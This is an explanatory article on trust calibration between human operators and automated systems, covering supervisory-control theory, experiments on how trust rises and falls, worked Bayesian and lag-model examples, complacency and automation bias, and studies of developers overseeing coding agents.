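# Trust calibration when an automated system controls what its human operator sees

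## The operator, the machine and the display between them

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how well the machine performs. The idea belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and it applies mainly to jobs in which people no longer run a process by hand. Pilots, power-station operators and water-network engineers spend much of their time watching automatic systems, adjusting them occasionally and stepping in when something goes wrong. Operators who trust such a system too much will miss its failures, while those who trust it too little will spend hours checking equipment that works, or switch it off. To judge how much to trust the machine, operators need evidence of how well it performs, and in many systems most of that evidence comes through the machine itself.

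### From the process to the operator's screen

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe a basic layout in which a computer sits between a human operator and a task. The computer reads sensors that measure the state of the task and drives motors, valves or other equipment in response, without waiting for the operator. It also sends information to a display, which the operator uses to decide whether to leave the computer alone, change its instructions or take over. Information about the task therefore passes through a sensor, a computer and a display before it reaches the operator, and any of the three can lose or alter it.

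Sheridan and Hennessy compare the operator to a manager who gives general directions to a staff, who work out the details and summarize the results for the manager. The human supervisor likewise "always sees and acts through the computer". The operator may therefore be unable to tell whether the computer is responding to feedback from the process or only following its instructions without any. They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. Monitoring, intervening and learning all depend on the display, since an operator cannot interrupt a failure that never appeared on the screen, or learn from it afterwards.

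### Three ways a machine can control the information

An operator may get sensor readings only through the machine. Before computers came to industrial boilers, operators had other sources of information. One operator, interviewed by the researcher Shoshana Zuboff in the 1980s, used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire in the furnace, and recalled that other men went by smell. The operator felt uncomfortable away from those sights and smells. This discomfort was reasonable, because a person in a distant control room can't check the dial against the sound of the boiler.

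A machine may also show only a selection or summary of the underlying readings, though the operator could in principle look at the readings themselves. Some selection is unavoidable because, as Sheridan and Hennessy point out, no supervisor can follow every event in a complex system. They add that a good display would give all the information a decision calls for and no more. They suggest that designers offer two views, one closer to the details of the task and one that works through an intermediary, an "honest and trustworthy broker". A machine's reporting policy is the rule that turns what it detects into what the operator sees. An engineer may write the rule, as when a warning light comes on above a set temperature, or a machine may learn it from data.

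Finally, a machine may write the account of its own work, as AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks) usually do. A coding agent edits files, runs tests and then writes a summary of what it did, and a busy user may read only the summary. A machine's statement about its own state, actions or results is a self-report, and the operator has to judge it as well as the work. Sheridan and Hennessy separated an operator's judgments of a system's performance from judgments of "its reports on its own performance". A system can perform well and report badly, or the reverse. For example, a controller may hold the pressure steady for years while its fault light is broken, and an agent may accomplish little but report it accurately.

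### Trust, trustworthiness and the match between them

Most later work takes its vocabulary from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator who could observe everything, or who had nothing to lose, would not need trust, which takes the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical.

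Lee and See define trust as an attitude, whereas other researchers had defined it as a willingness to take a risk or as the risky act itself. They distinguish these definitions using a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a pilot's wariness of an autopilot is a matter of trust, but the belief that it has failed twice this year is not, and neither is the intention to fly by hand or the decision to leave it on anyway because of a more urgent problem.

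A machine's trustworthiness is how well it performs and reports, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Sheridan and Hennessy stress that operators act on perceived rather than actual trustworthiness. Calibration is the correspondence between the two. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it.

Trust can be calibrated on average and still be wrong in particular cases, so Lee and See add two further measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better from worse performance. An operator who oversees three controllers that catch 95%, 75% and 55% of faults, and treats each as if it caught 75%, has poor resolution. The operator's trust is right on average but too low for the best controller and too high for the worst. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of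 the machine or a particular time. An operator with high functional specificity might trust a controller to run a pump but not to diagnose it. An operator with high temporal specificity might trust a gauge less during a hard frost and return to the old level after the thaw. Someone with low temporal specificity follows only the long-run record, and so reacts late when conditions change.

These measures explain why Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They call automation trustworthy if it performs efficiently and reliably, and trustable if it helps people rely on it to the right degree. These aims can conflict, because the best-performing algorithm may be so complex that operators cannot tell when it is likely to fail. The operator and the algorithm together may then get better results if the algorithm is simpler, even if it is less capable.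 How often this tradeoff is worthwhile was an open question when they wrote.

### Trusting and relying

Reliance is the act of using a machine's output, or leaving the machine to work, without checking. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not fully determine it. Lee and See describe an operator who trusts an automatic system and intends to use it but has no time to engage it. Self-confidence also matters, since operators who rate their own skill highly and the machine poorly tend to keep manual control.

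People can also rely on what they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science and had them compare human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems, some correct and some not. The students thought well of their teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They thought poorly of AI tools, which they said invented facts and were weak at mathematics, but used them heavily because the tools were private and always available. One student who called AI terrible at mathematics said it was the only option at two in the morning. The students based their trust on competence, but convenience and fear of embarrassment determined whom they asked. Eight interviews, with reliance measured largely by stated preferences, show this mechanism but cannot show how common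 the pattern is.

A much larger survey supports this. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which draws on answers from more than 49,000 developers, reports that programmers' use of AI tools rose while their trust in them fell. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 47.1% use the tools daily and another 17.7% weekly, while 46% distrust their accuracy and 33% trust it. If those percentages describe the same group, at least a tenth of it uses the tools every week despite distrusting their accuracy. However, using a tool does not always mean relying on it in the sense above, since a programmer may test every line of code it generates.

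*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes trust, a broad impression of a system, from reliance, a case-by-case choice to accept or reject a given piece of advice. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reviews work by McGrath and colleagues, whose three-item trust questionnaire predicted people's intention to rely on an AI system. But a trust score, high or low, cannot establish good judgment, which depends on whether trust changes with the evidence and whether the person's action suits the risk. People's dependence on a machine doesn't show that it deserves their trust either, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites reviews that warn against assuming so.

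### Misuse and disuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, and disuse is neglect or underuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with pilots who trusted their autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Less visibly, both errors also misdirect the operator's attention. According to the University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* (2019), overtrust leaves a machine running too long without human intervention, and undertrust takes up time the operator needs for other tasks.

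Overtrust tends to produce misuse and distrust tends to produce disuse, but the students who relied on tools they doubted show that this isn't always so. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the emergency is.

### A pumping station with one gauge

An imaginary remote pumping station shows why the rarity of faults matters. The station has one pressure gauge, which only its controller reads. At the end of each shift, the controller sends a distant operator a single word, either "normal" or "fault". Faults occur in 2% of shifts. The controller reports 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 3% of shifts without one.

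Research on alarms distinguishes two operator responses, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the machine signals a problem, here by sending a crew after a "fault" report. Reliance, in this narrower sense, is taking no action while the machine signals no problem, here by leaving the station alone after a "normal" report. Over 10,000 shifts, the reports would on average be distributed as follows.

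| | Controller reports "fault" | Controller reports "normal" | All shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| No fault | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 484 | 9,516 | 10,000 |

Of the 484 shifts with a "fault" report, 190 (about 39%) have a real fault. Of the 9,516 shifts with a "normal" report, 10 (about 0.1%) have a fault. An operator who expects a "fault" report to be right 95% of the time has confused the chance of a "fault" report given a fault with the chance of a fault given a "fault" report.

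Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer directly:

P(fault, given a "fault" report) = (0.02 × 0.95) ÷ (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.39

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before any report, the odds of a fault are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The strength of a report is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if there is a fault divided by its probability if there is none. For "fault" the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.03, or about 32. For "normal" it is 0.05 ÷ 0.97, or about one nineteenth. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio. A "fault" report therefore moves the odds from 1 to 49 to about 32 to 49, which is a probability of 39%, as before. A "normal" report moves them to about 1 to 950.

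A "fault" report is strong evidence of a fault, but a crew that responds to it will find nothing wrong on most visits. The controller's two possible reports also deserve very different degrees of belief, so an operator who trusts the two equally cannot be well calibrated about both.

Even an excellent detector can give mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare. Parasuraman and Hancock, in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), considered a collision alarm for cars that detects 99.23% of impending collisions and gives a false alarm in only 0.5% of other events. If one event in a thousand is an impending collision, one alarm in six is true. If one in ten thousand is, about one alarm in fifty is true. If a designer then makes the alarm sensitive enough to catch 99.9% of collisions, only one alarm in 286 is true.

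These results depend on rates that someone has to estimate. At the pumping station, the 2%, the 95% and the 3% might come from inspection records or from tests with deliberate faults. The controller's own reports are not enough, because a tally would show that it reports a fault in about 4.8% of shifts, but not how many of those shifts had one. Parasuraman and Hancock took their estimate of how often collisions threaten on a real road from other researchers' simulation, which used data from speed detectors buried in an interstate highway in Albuquerque. Even that estimate was rough, because the drivers had already been braking to avoid trouble. The figures of 39% and 0.1% also assume that the controller is working. If its gauge jams at a healthy pressure, the controller will report "normal" whatever happens to the pump, and the 0.1% no longer applies.

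## How trust rises and falls with experience

The pumping-station calculation started from known error rates, which most operators never see. They judge a machine by what others tell them and how it behaves, and they revise that judgment as they work. Since about 1990, researchers have tracked these changes trial by trial, often in simulated factories.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. Performance is the machine's record of achieving the operator's goals. Process is how the machine works, particularly whether its algorithms suit the situation and make sense to the operator. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that. At the pumping station, an operator might trust the controller because it caught the last dozen faults, because the operator knows how it interprets the pressure readings,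 or because the manual describes it as a fault detector for this type of pump. People also infer one kind of information from another. They may take a long run of correct reports as evidence of a sound algorithm, or use a clear statement of purpose to predict how the machine will perform. According to Lee and See, trust based on several kinds of information tends to be stable, while trust based on only one can collapse quickly.

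Psychologists who studied couples had proposed that trust starts with predictability, moves on to dependability and ends in faith. Muir, an early researcher on trust in machines, expected operators' trust to develop in the same order. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reported the reverse in tests on a simulated milk-pasteurisation plant. At first, overall trust in the plant most closely followed operators' faith that it would cope with situations they had not yet met. Later it followed dependability, and finally predictability. Lee and See's explanation is that a new operator has no record of the machine's performance but often has a written description of what it is for.

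The finding has not replicated well. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 students, a larger group than the original. Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout, and again at most stages of a later experiment with engineering students. All of these results come from regressions on small groups' questionnaire answers, so the exact order remains uncertain. Lee and See's explanation does not depend on a fixed order, because they argue that trust develops from whatever information is available. An operator with only a manual will judge by purpose, while one with a year of records can judge by performance.

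### Faults in the pasteurisation plant

The best-known experiments on how trust changes are Lee and Moray's, published in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran a simulated plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the 1992 experiment as 10 training and 50 experimental trials over three days, with pump faults on trials 26 and 40. After each trial, participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale. According to *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024), the pump failed on a single trial one day and on every trial another day.

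Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply, though not instantly, after the faults. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), a dissertation covering four experiments on the plant, John Lee reports that the effects of both transient and continuous faults were spread over several trials. After a transient fault, trust recovered gradually but did not return to its earlier level. During a continuous fault, trust declined until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it.

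Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, note that Lee and Moray's participants produced less after a transient fault but soon recovered, while a chronic fault lowered their trust without lowering their output. Lee and Moray explained that operators made up for the bad pump with their own skill, which took more work. A manager who looked only at output would have missed both the chronic fault and the loss of trust.

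### Trust as a first-order lag

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, which Dekarske and colleagues give in this form:

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 the one before. φ₁ sets how much of the previous trial's trust carries over. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of the plant's output and of a fault, and φ₂ and φ₃ adjust the influence of the previous trial's output and fault. The term a(t) is random variation. Trust thus depends on recent output and faults and on the operator's earlier trust.

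A simpler equation, known as a first-order lag, keeps the main idea:

new trust = old trust + k × (latest performance − old trust)

The constant k lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far trust moves towards the latest evidence. Suppose k is 0.3, and an operator's trust and a controller's performance both start at 80 out of 100. If a fault then reduces performance to 20, trust falls to 80 + 0.3 × (20 − 80) = 62 on the first faulty trial. If the next trial is normal, trust rises to 62 + 0.3 × (80 − 62) = 67.4. If the fault continues, trust falls to 62 + 0.3 × (20 − 62) = 49.4. The table shows both cases for six trials.

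| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts for trial 2 only | Trust if the fault continues from trial 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| 3 | 67.4 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 71.2 | 40.6 |
| 5 | 73.8 | 34.4 |
| 6 | 75.7 | 30.1 |

After the brief fault, each good trial closes 30% of the remaining gap, so about half of the lost trust returns after two good trials. In the continuing case, performance falls to 20 immediately, but trust is still above 30 after five bad trials. The operator overtrusts the controller throughout this decline, even though trust is moving in the right direction. A larger k would shorten the delay, but it would also make trust change more after a single unlucky trial. Lee and See connect this speed of adjustment to temporal specificity.

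The simple lag eventually returns trust to 80, whereas the trust of Lee and Moray's participants stayed below its starting point. The lag also has no term for how well operators understand a fault, so it cannot represent those in the plant who stopped losing trust in a faulty pump once they knew how to manage it.

### Why recovery is often incomplete

Lee and See suggest that trust stalls in its recovery because operators stop seeing how the automation performs. Someone who switches a pump to manual control can no longer see how the automatic controller would have handled it. If the controller is then repaired, the operator has little chance to find out.

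Trust recovered fully in other experiments, including several that Jieun Lee cites from research on automated driving. In one, Kraus and colleagues (2019) studied drivers of a simulated car that occasionally asked them to take over. Trust dropped just after such a request, then resumed rising as the car drove without error. These drivers kept seeing the automation at work, which fits Lee and See's explanation. But a request to take over may also be a milder failure than a pump that does not respond.

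Trust depends on the kind of fault as well as its size. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects lowers trust more than a large but constant error, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. Early experience also has a lasting effect. People trust a machine less if it starts out unreliable and improves than if it starts out reliable and gets worse.

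The evidence on whether distrust spreads from one system to others is mixed. In Lee and Moray's plant, a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar but independent ones. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which one inaccurate system lowered people's trust in similar, independent systems and led them to verify those systems more often.

### Trust and self-confidence

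An operator deciding whether to take over has to judge both the machine's performance and their own. In John Lee's second experiment, participants rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. A time-series model that combined these ratings with each person's standing bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much participants used the automatic controllers. The result held in a third experiment with different faults, where the individual biases also matched participants' general attitudes to automation.

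Those percentages are high, but they reflect self-confidence and personal bias as well as trust. Models of this type also predict each value partly from earlier ones, so some of the fit probably reflects habit, or what Lee and See call inertia.

Self-confidence also affects how people respond to a machine's errors. Lee and See cite a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way. Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. In another experiment they cite, people were more confident in themselves than in an automatic system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. An operator who judges the machine accurately could therefore still take over when it would have done better.

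Small initial differences in trust can also grow. An operator who is slightly more willing to engage the controller will see it work and come to trust it more, while a warier colleague stays with manual control and learns nothing new about the controller. John Lee and Moray found that people tended to settle into either fully automatic or fully manual control, and Lee and See think this feedback may be the reason.

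### How much faster trust falls than it grows

Good and bad experiences generally affect people's trust by different amounts, whereas the simple lag treats them the same. Yang and colleagues tested this with 75 participants, who first studied a set of pictures. On each of 40 trials, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, saw a recommendation from a computer aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did.

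When the aid made an error, participants lost more trust in it if their own final answer was also wrong. A correct recommendation raised their trust more if they had first chosen the wrong picture. Their trust therefore depended partly on how they had fared, which is a poor guide to how often the aid is right.

People also differ in how quickly they gain and lose trust. For *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), Williams, Chapman and colleagues asked 51 people to supervise a simulated team of robots searching for survivors. The participants adjusted how widely the robots spread out and reported changes in their trust in steps of 5%. The researchers fitted a switched linear model, which uses one lag equation when performance is below expectation and another when it is above. A first-order model was enough, because a longer memory hardly changed the predictions.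 They classed 59.2% of participants as ambivalent, meaning their trust faded at similar rates in both conditions. Another 32.6% were quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, and about 8% were the reverse.

Williams and colleagues grouped participants by how much of their trust carried over from one moment to the next, not by how strongly it responded to performance, so their results don't show that only a third of people react more strongly to bad news. In the equations for the ambivalent group, performance has a weight of about 24 when it is below expectation and about 9 when it is above. For all participants pooled, the weights are much closer, at 13.6 and 11.1. The equations for the group that was quick to lose trust have negative weights, which would mean, taken literally, that better performance lowered trust. The study supports the view that people differ, but its proportions are rough,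 and the smallest group contained only about four people.

Even a moderate asymmetry can keep trust miscalibrated in the long run. Suppose the controller in the earlier example has a fault in one trial out of ten, so its performance averages 74. If k is 0.3 for both gains and losses, trust will also average 74. If k stays at 0.3 for losses but is only 0.1 for gains, average trust settles at 65. The operator then permanently undertrusts the controller, despite seeing every result.

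The size of the asymmetry also depends on whether one measures single events or totals. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) simulated both the humans and the robots. Kalluri programmed each failure to count 1.5 times as much as a success, a figure the paper attributes to a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues. Over whole runs, though, the total trust lost was only 0.07 to 0.55 times the total gained. Kalluri attributes this to the scarcity of failures and the chance to repair trust between them. Scarcity cannot be the whole reason, because the ratio was still only 0.53 when the robots were 30% reliable, so the rules for repairing trust must account for much of the result. The simulation shows that a strong reaction to each failure need not produce a net loss of trust over time, but it is not new evidence about how people react.

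### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to infer it from what people say or do. The most direct method is a rating scale. Lee and Moray asked participants to rate how predictable and dependable the plant was, and how much faith and trust they had in it. Dekarske and colleagues warn that such instructions may have encouraged people to base their trust on the plant's performance and disregard outside causes. Frequent questions also interrupt the work, so some researchers ask only one each time. Wischnewski and colleagues consider this less reliable than a validated questionnaire.

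Many researchers prefer to observe behaviour, which they regard as more objective. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which participants searched a set of images for dangerous vehicles, either checking each image themselves or delegating it to an automated aid. The researchers could work out the ideal number to delegate from the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy, and so could count, for example, 18 delegated images as overtrust and 10 as undertrust. But a participant might delegate 18 images just to save effort, much as the students described earlier used AI tools for convenience despite doubting them.

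Calibration is harder to measure than trust because it also requires measuring the machine's reliability. In the 96 studies that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed, the most common method was to compare people's average trust in a more reliable system and a less reliable one. A difference shows that people can tell the two systems apart, but not that either level of trust is right, since they might overtrust both.

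Studies of AI advice commonly measure how often people agree with the machine. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) points out that researchers use this measure for both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although the concepts differ. Under the definition the paper cites, trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. But a person may agree with a machine for other reasons, such as having reached the same answer independently.

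An agreement rate alone may not show whether an operator can tell an aid's good answers from its bad ones. Suppose an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, and two operators each accept 90 of its answers, for an agreement rate of 90%. The first accepts the 90 correct answers and rejects the 10 wrong ones. The second accepts answers without regard to whether they are correct, and so on average accepts 81 correct answers and 9 wrong ones.

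Better experimental design can meet much of this objection. If researchers randomly assign people to a more or less reliable aid, and those with the more reliable aid come to rely on it more, then the aid's reliability caused the extra reliance, at least on average. Researchers can also record each person's answer before showing the machine's, as Yang and colleagues did, to distinguish people who already agreed with the machine from those it influenced. Guo and colleagues (2024) offer a more formal defence, using statistical decision theory to compare people's reliance with the best possible use of the same information. Their method requires a known value for each outcome and a benchmark for ideal behaviour.

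Benk and Sokol reply that those requirements restrict the method to well-defined problems. They imagine a hiker who asks an AI system for the shorter of two paths before a storm, gets the right answer and is injured on a path without shelter. Knowing whether the hiker trusted the system to the right degree doesn't help much in judging whether the decision was good. The objection is strong for open-ended decisions but much weaker for a pump or a gauge, where there is a correct reading and someone can estimate the consequences of an error. Benk and Sokol accept that trust calibration is useful for such problems.

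### Experiments in which people could see the results

All of the experiments on people detailed above let participants see something of the true results. Lee and Moray's operators could judge the plant by its output. Yang and colleagues told participants whether each final answer was right, which also revealed whether the aid had been right. Dekarske and colleagues, who tested 80 people with simulated search agents, displayed the true number of targets after every trial. Participants in the study by Williams and colleagues saw each confirmed survivor on the screen and received a score at the end. Operators often lack such feedback, and without it their trust may develop quite differently.

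Muir and Moray came closest to testing a machine that misinforms its operator, because they sometimes falsified the pump's display. In Jieun Lee's replication, the display showed the true pumping rate, a rate 10% too high, or a rate with random errors. When the pump worked properly, students rated their overall trust in it at 83.8 out of 100 with the true display, 82.5 with the display that was always too high, and 74.7 with the erratic one. Across all the pump conditions, only the erratic display lowered trust by a statistically significant amount. These averages come from just nine students, because the other three let their plants run dry. The steady error barely lowered trust in the pump, even though all nine students could see at the bottom of the screen what share of the milk they had successfully pasteurised.

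## How trust changes what the operator checks

Outside the laboratory, operators usually have to seek out a machine's results by opening a log, walking to a gauge or reading the code. People check a machine less often when they trust it, so trust affects how much evidence they gather about whether the machine deserves that trust.

### The loop between trust and checking

The fourth experiment in Lee's dissertation examined which information operators used to run the simulated pasteurisation plant. They monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. Muir and Moray reported the same relationship in their own plant. Both findings are correlations, so trust may not explain the whole difference in monitoring. A faulty pump gives an operator a practical reason to watch it as well as a reason to distrust it.

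Monitoring affects trust in turn. An operator who checks less finds fewer errors, takes this as a sign that the machine is performing well, and keeps trusting it or checks even less. Suppose a machine files 200 reports, 5% of them wrong, and the operator learns of an error only by checking. The table shows what the operator would find at three levels of checking, assuming the operator picks reports at random and recognises every error.

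| Reports checked | Errors found, on average | Errors found as a share of all 200 reports | Chance of finding no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 5 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.5% | 36% |

An operator who starts checking a tenth as many reports, and counts every unchecked one as correct, will think the machine has become ten times more accurate when only the amount of checking has changed. Dividing the errors found by the number of reports checked avoids this mistake, since one error in 20 is still 5%. But at that error rate, 20 checks will find no errors more than a third of the time, and even a careful operator may then feel justified in checking less. This can continue until an error does obvious damage.

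Distrust can sustain itself too, but mainly when it leads to disuse. While a distrusted controller keeps running, the operator monitors it more closely and will see any improvement, so trust can recover. If the operator switches the controller off and works by hand, a technician could repair it without the operator seeing the improvement. Lee and See's model includes this feedback loop, with trust guiding reliance and reliance affecting how trust develops.

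### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers use the term "complacency" for inadequate monitoring of automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance, in two experiments with 40 people on a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, participants kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engines for malfunctions. They had to step in whenever the routine missed one. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either 87.5% or 56.25%, and alternated between those two levels every ten minutes for the rest.

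After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, while those whose routine varied in reliability detected 82%. In the other experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Poor monitoring therefore required both constant reliability and other tasks that competed for attention.

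The misses might have occurred because the gauges were at the edge of the screen, so Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved them to the centre in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* (1997). Twelve new participants still monitored the constant routine poorly and the changing one well.

A related problem, automation bias, arises when people rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for information themselves. It leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), they divided 80 student volunteers into two groups on a basic flight simulator. Both groups had flight instruments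 that were always correct, and one group also had a computer aid.

Participants with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while those with only instruments responded to 97% of the same events. Participants with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong recommendations, even though their instruments showed otherwise. The instruments were an independent source of information, but they helped these participants little because the participants often did not check them or did not act on them.

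In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which also affected teams. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. A person may look at a gauge without taking in the reading, so requiring operators to look may not be enough.

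Training can lead operators to check an automated aid's output more carefully. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 participants use an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process plant. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could fail, though their checks were still incomplete.

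Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that attributing omission errors to "over-reliance" assumes a cause that may be wrong. Drawing partly on a case study in health care, they describe several other ways people can miss a problem when an alerting system is silent. At the pumping station, for example, an operator might look carefully at an ambiguous pressure trace and judge it harmless because the controller has reported "normal". Telling that operator to check more often would not help, because the operator had already checked the trace. Alberdi et al. warn that managers who assume over-reliance tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause.

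### When less checking is reasonable

Moray and Inagaki made a more basic objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). An operator with several tasks cannot watch everything, and should look less often at a machine that rarely fails. They argued that researchers may call an operator complacent only if the operator checks less often than the best strategy requires. Missed failures are not enough to show complacency, because even the best strategy will miss some. For instance, an operator who looks at a gauge every ten minutes will miss 60% of faults that last four minutes and then clear, even if ten minutes is a sensible interval. The best interval depends on how often faults occur, how much harm they do, and how much time and attention the checks take.

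By this standard, a 33% detection rate does not prove that anyone was complacent. Participants in the 1993 experiment had two other tasks, and those with a steady routine may have been right to concentrate on them.

The 1997 replication provides some evidence against the idea that participants with the constant routine sensibly shifted their attention from the gauges to their other tasks. If they had, they should have done better at those tasks, but Singh and colleagues found no such tradeoff. With six people in each group, though, they could easily have missed a modest one.

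Bahner and colleagues addressed the objection more directly by measuring checking itself. For each diagnosis, they identified the plant readings a person would need to confirm it, then recorded which ones participants opened. Participants opened too few to confirm the diagnoses, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked especially little. This shows that people accepted advice they had not verified. It doesn't quite show that they should have checked more, since full verification takes time and may not be worthwhile for every diagnosis. The objection therefore still applies to this evidence, because whether a low rate of checking is a mistake depends on how often the machine is wrong and how serious its errors are.

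### False alarms and missed events

Operators may respond differently to a machine's warnings than to the absence of warnings. Meyer, who introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance, argued that a different kind of error affects each. False alarms reduce compliance, so people respond to warnings slowly or not at all. Missed events reduce reliance, so people keep checking the underlying process even when there is no warning.

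Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether compliance and reliance are separate in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). Thirty-two students did a tracking task while an imperfect automatic aid helped them watch for system failures. An aid that missed many events appeared to reduce only reliance. An aid that raised many false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more than the misses did. The two responses are therefore partly linked, perhaps because a run of false alarms makes the whole machine seem unreliable.

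Operators also learn about false alarms more easily than about missed events. Over 10,000 shifts at the pumping station, the controller would raise 294 false alarms and miss 10 faults. If the operator sends a crew after every "fault" report, the crew will discover all 294 false alarms. Nobody visits after a "normal" report, so the operator will learn of the 10 missed faults only if they cause visible trouble. The operator's experience will therefore weaken compliance but barely change reliance.

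If the operator then stops sending crews, they also stop getting evidence about the alarms. The 190 real faults among the 484 "fault" reports would go unconfirmed, and the operator could not tell if a technician had made the alarm more accurate. This is the distrust loop again, but it affects only the warnings, because the operator still relies on the absence of a warning. Some loss of compliance is reasonable when 61% of warnings are false. For example, an operator might look for a second sign of trouble before sending a crew. But ignoring every warning would leave almost all the faults the controller had caught without a response.

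### People who supervise coding agents

Many programmers now face a similar problem every day with coding agents. An agent typically asks its user for permission before certain actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. Most of these actions are harmless, so the prompts resemble an alarm that is nearly always false. The user can also check the agent's plan beforehand, watch it work or review the finished code.

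*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at a single large technology company, conducted in July and August 2025. These developers put effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan, but rarely watched the agent as it worked. They reviewed the results afterwards, using shortcuts. Some judged the work by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. Several deferred to the agent and checked its work least when they did not know the technology and so were least able to notice a mistake.

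Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, much as Moray and Inagaki defended operators who do not watch everything. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made it easier to skip monitoring, but the same habits would be riskier on longer tasks.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use an agent called Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four concentrated while planning the task. Their attention dropped when the agent began producing long streams of text, and two of them looked away from the screen. Afterwards, none could correctly say how many functions the script contained, and only two could summarise the first function. The engineers had mostly judged the script by whether the Excel file looked right. With four people, one task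 and no comparison group, the study illustrates how attention can fade but cannot show how often it does. Engineers may also not need to remember how many functions are in a short script.

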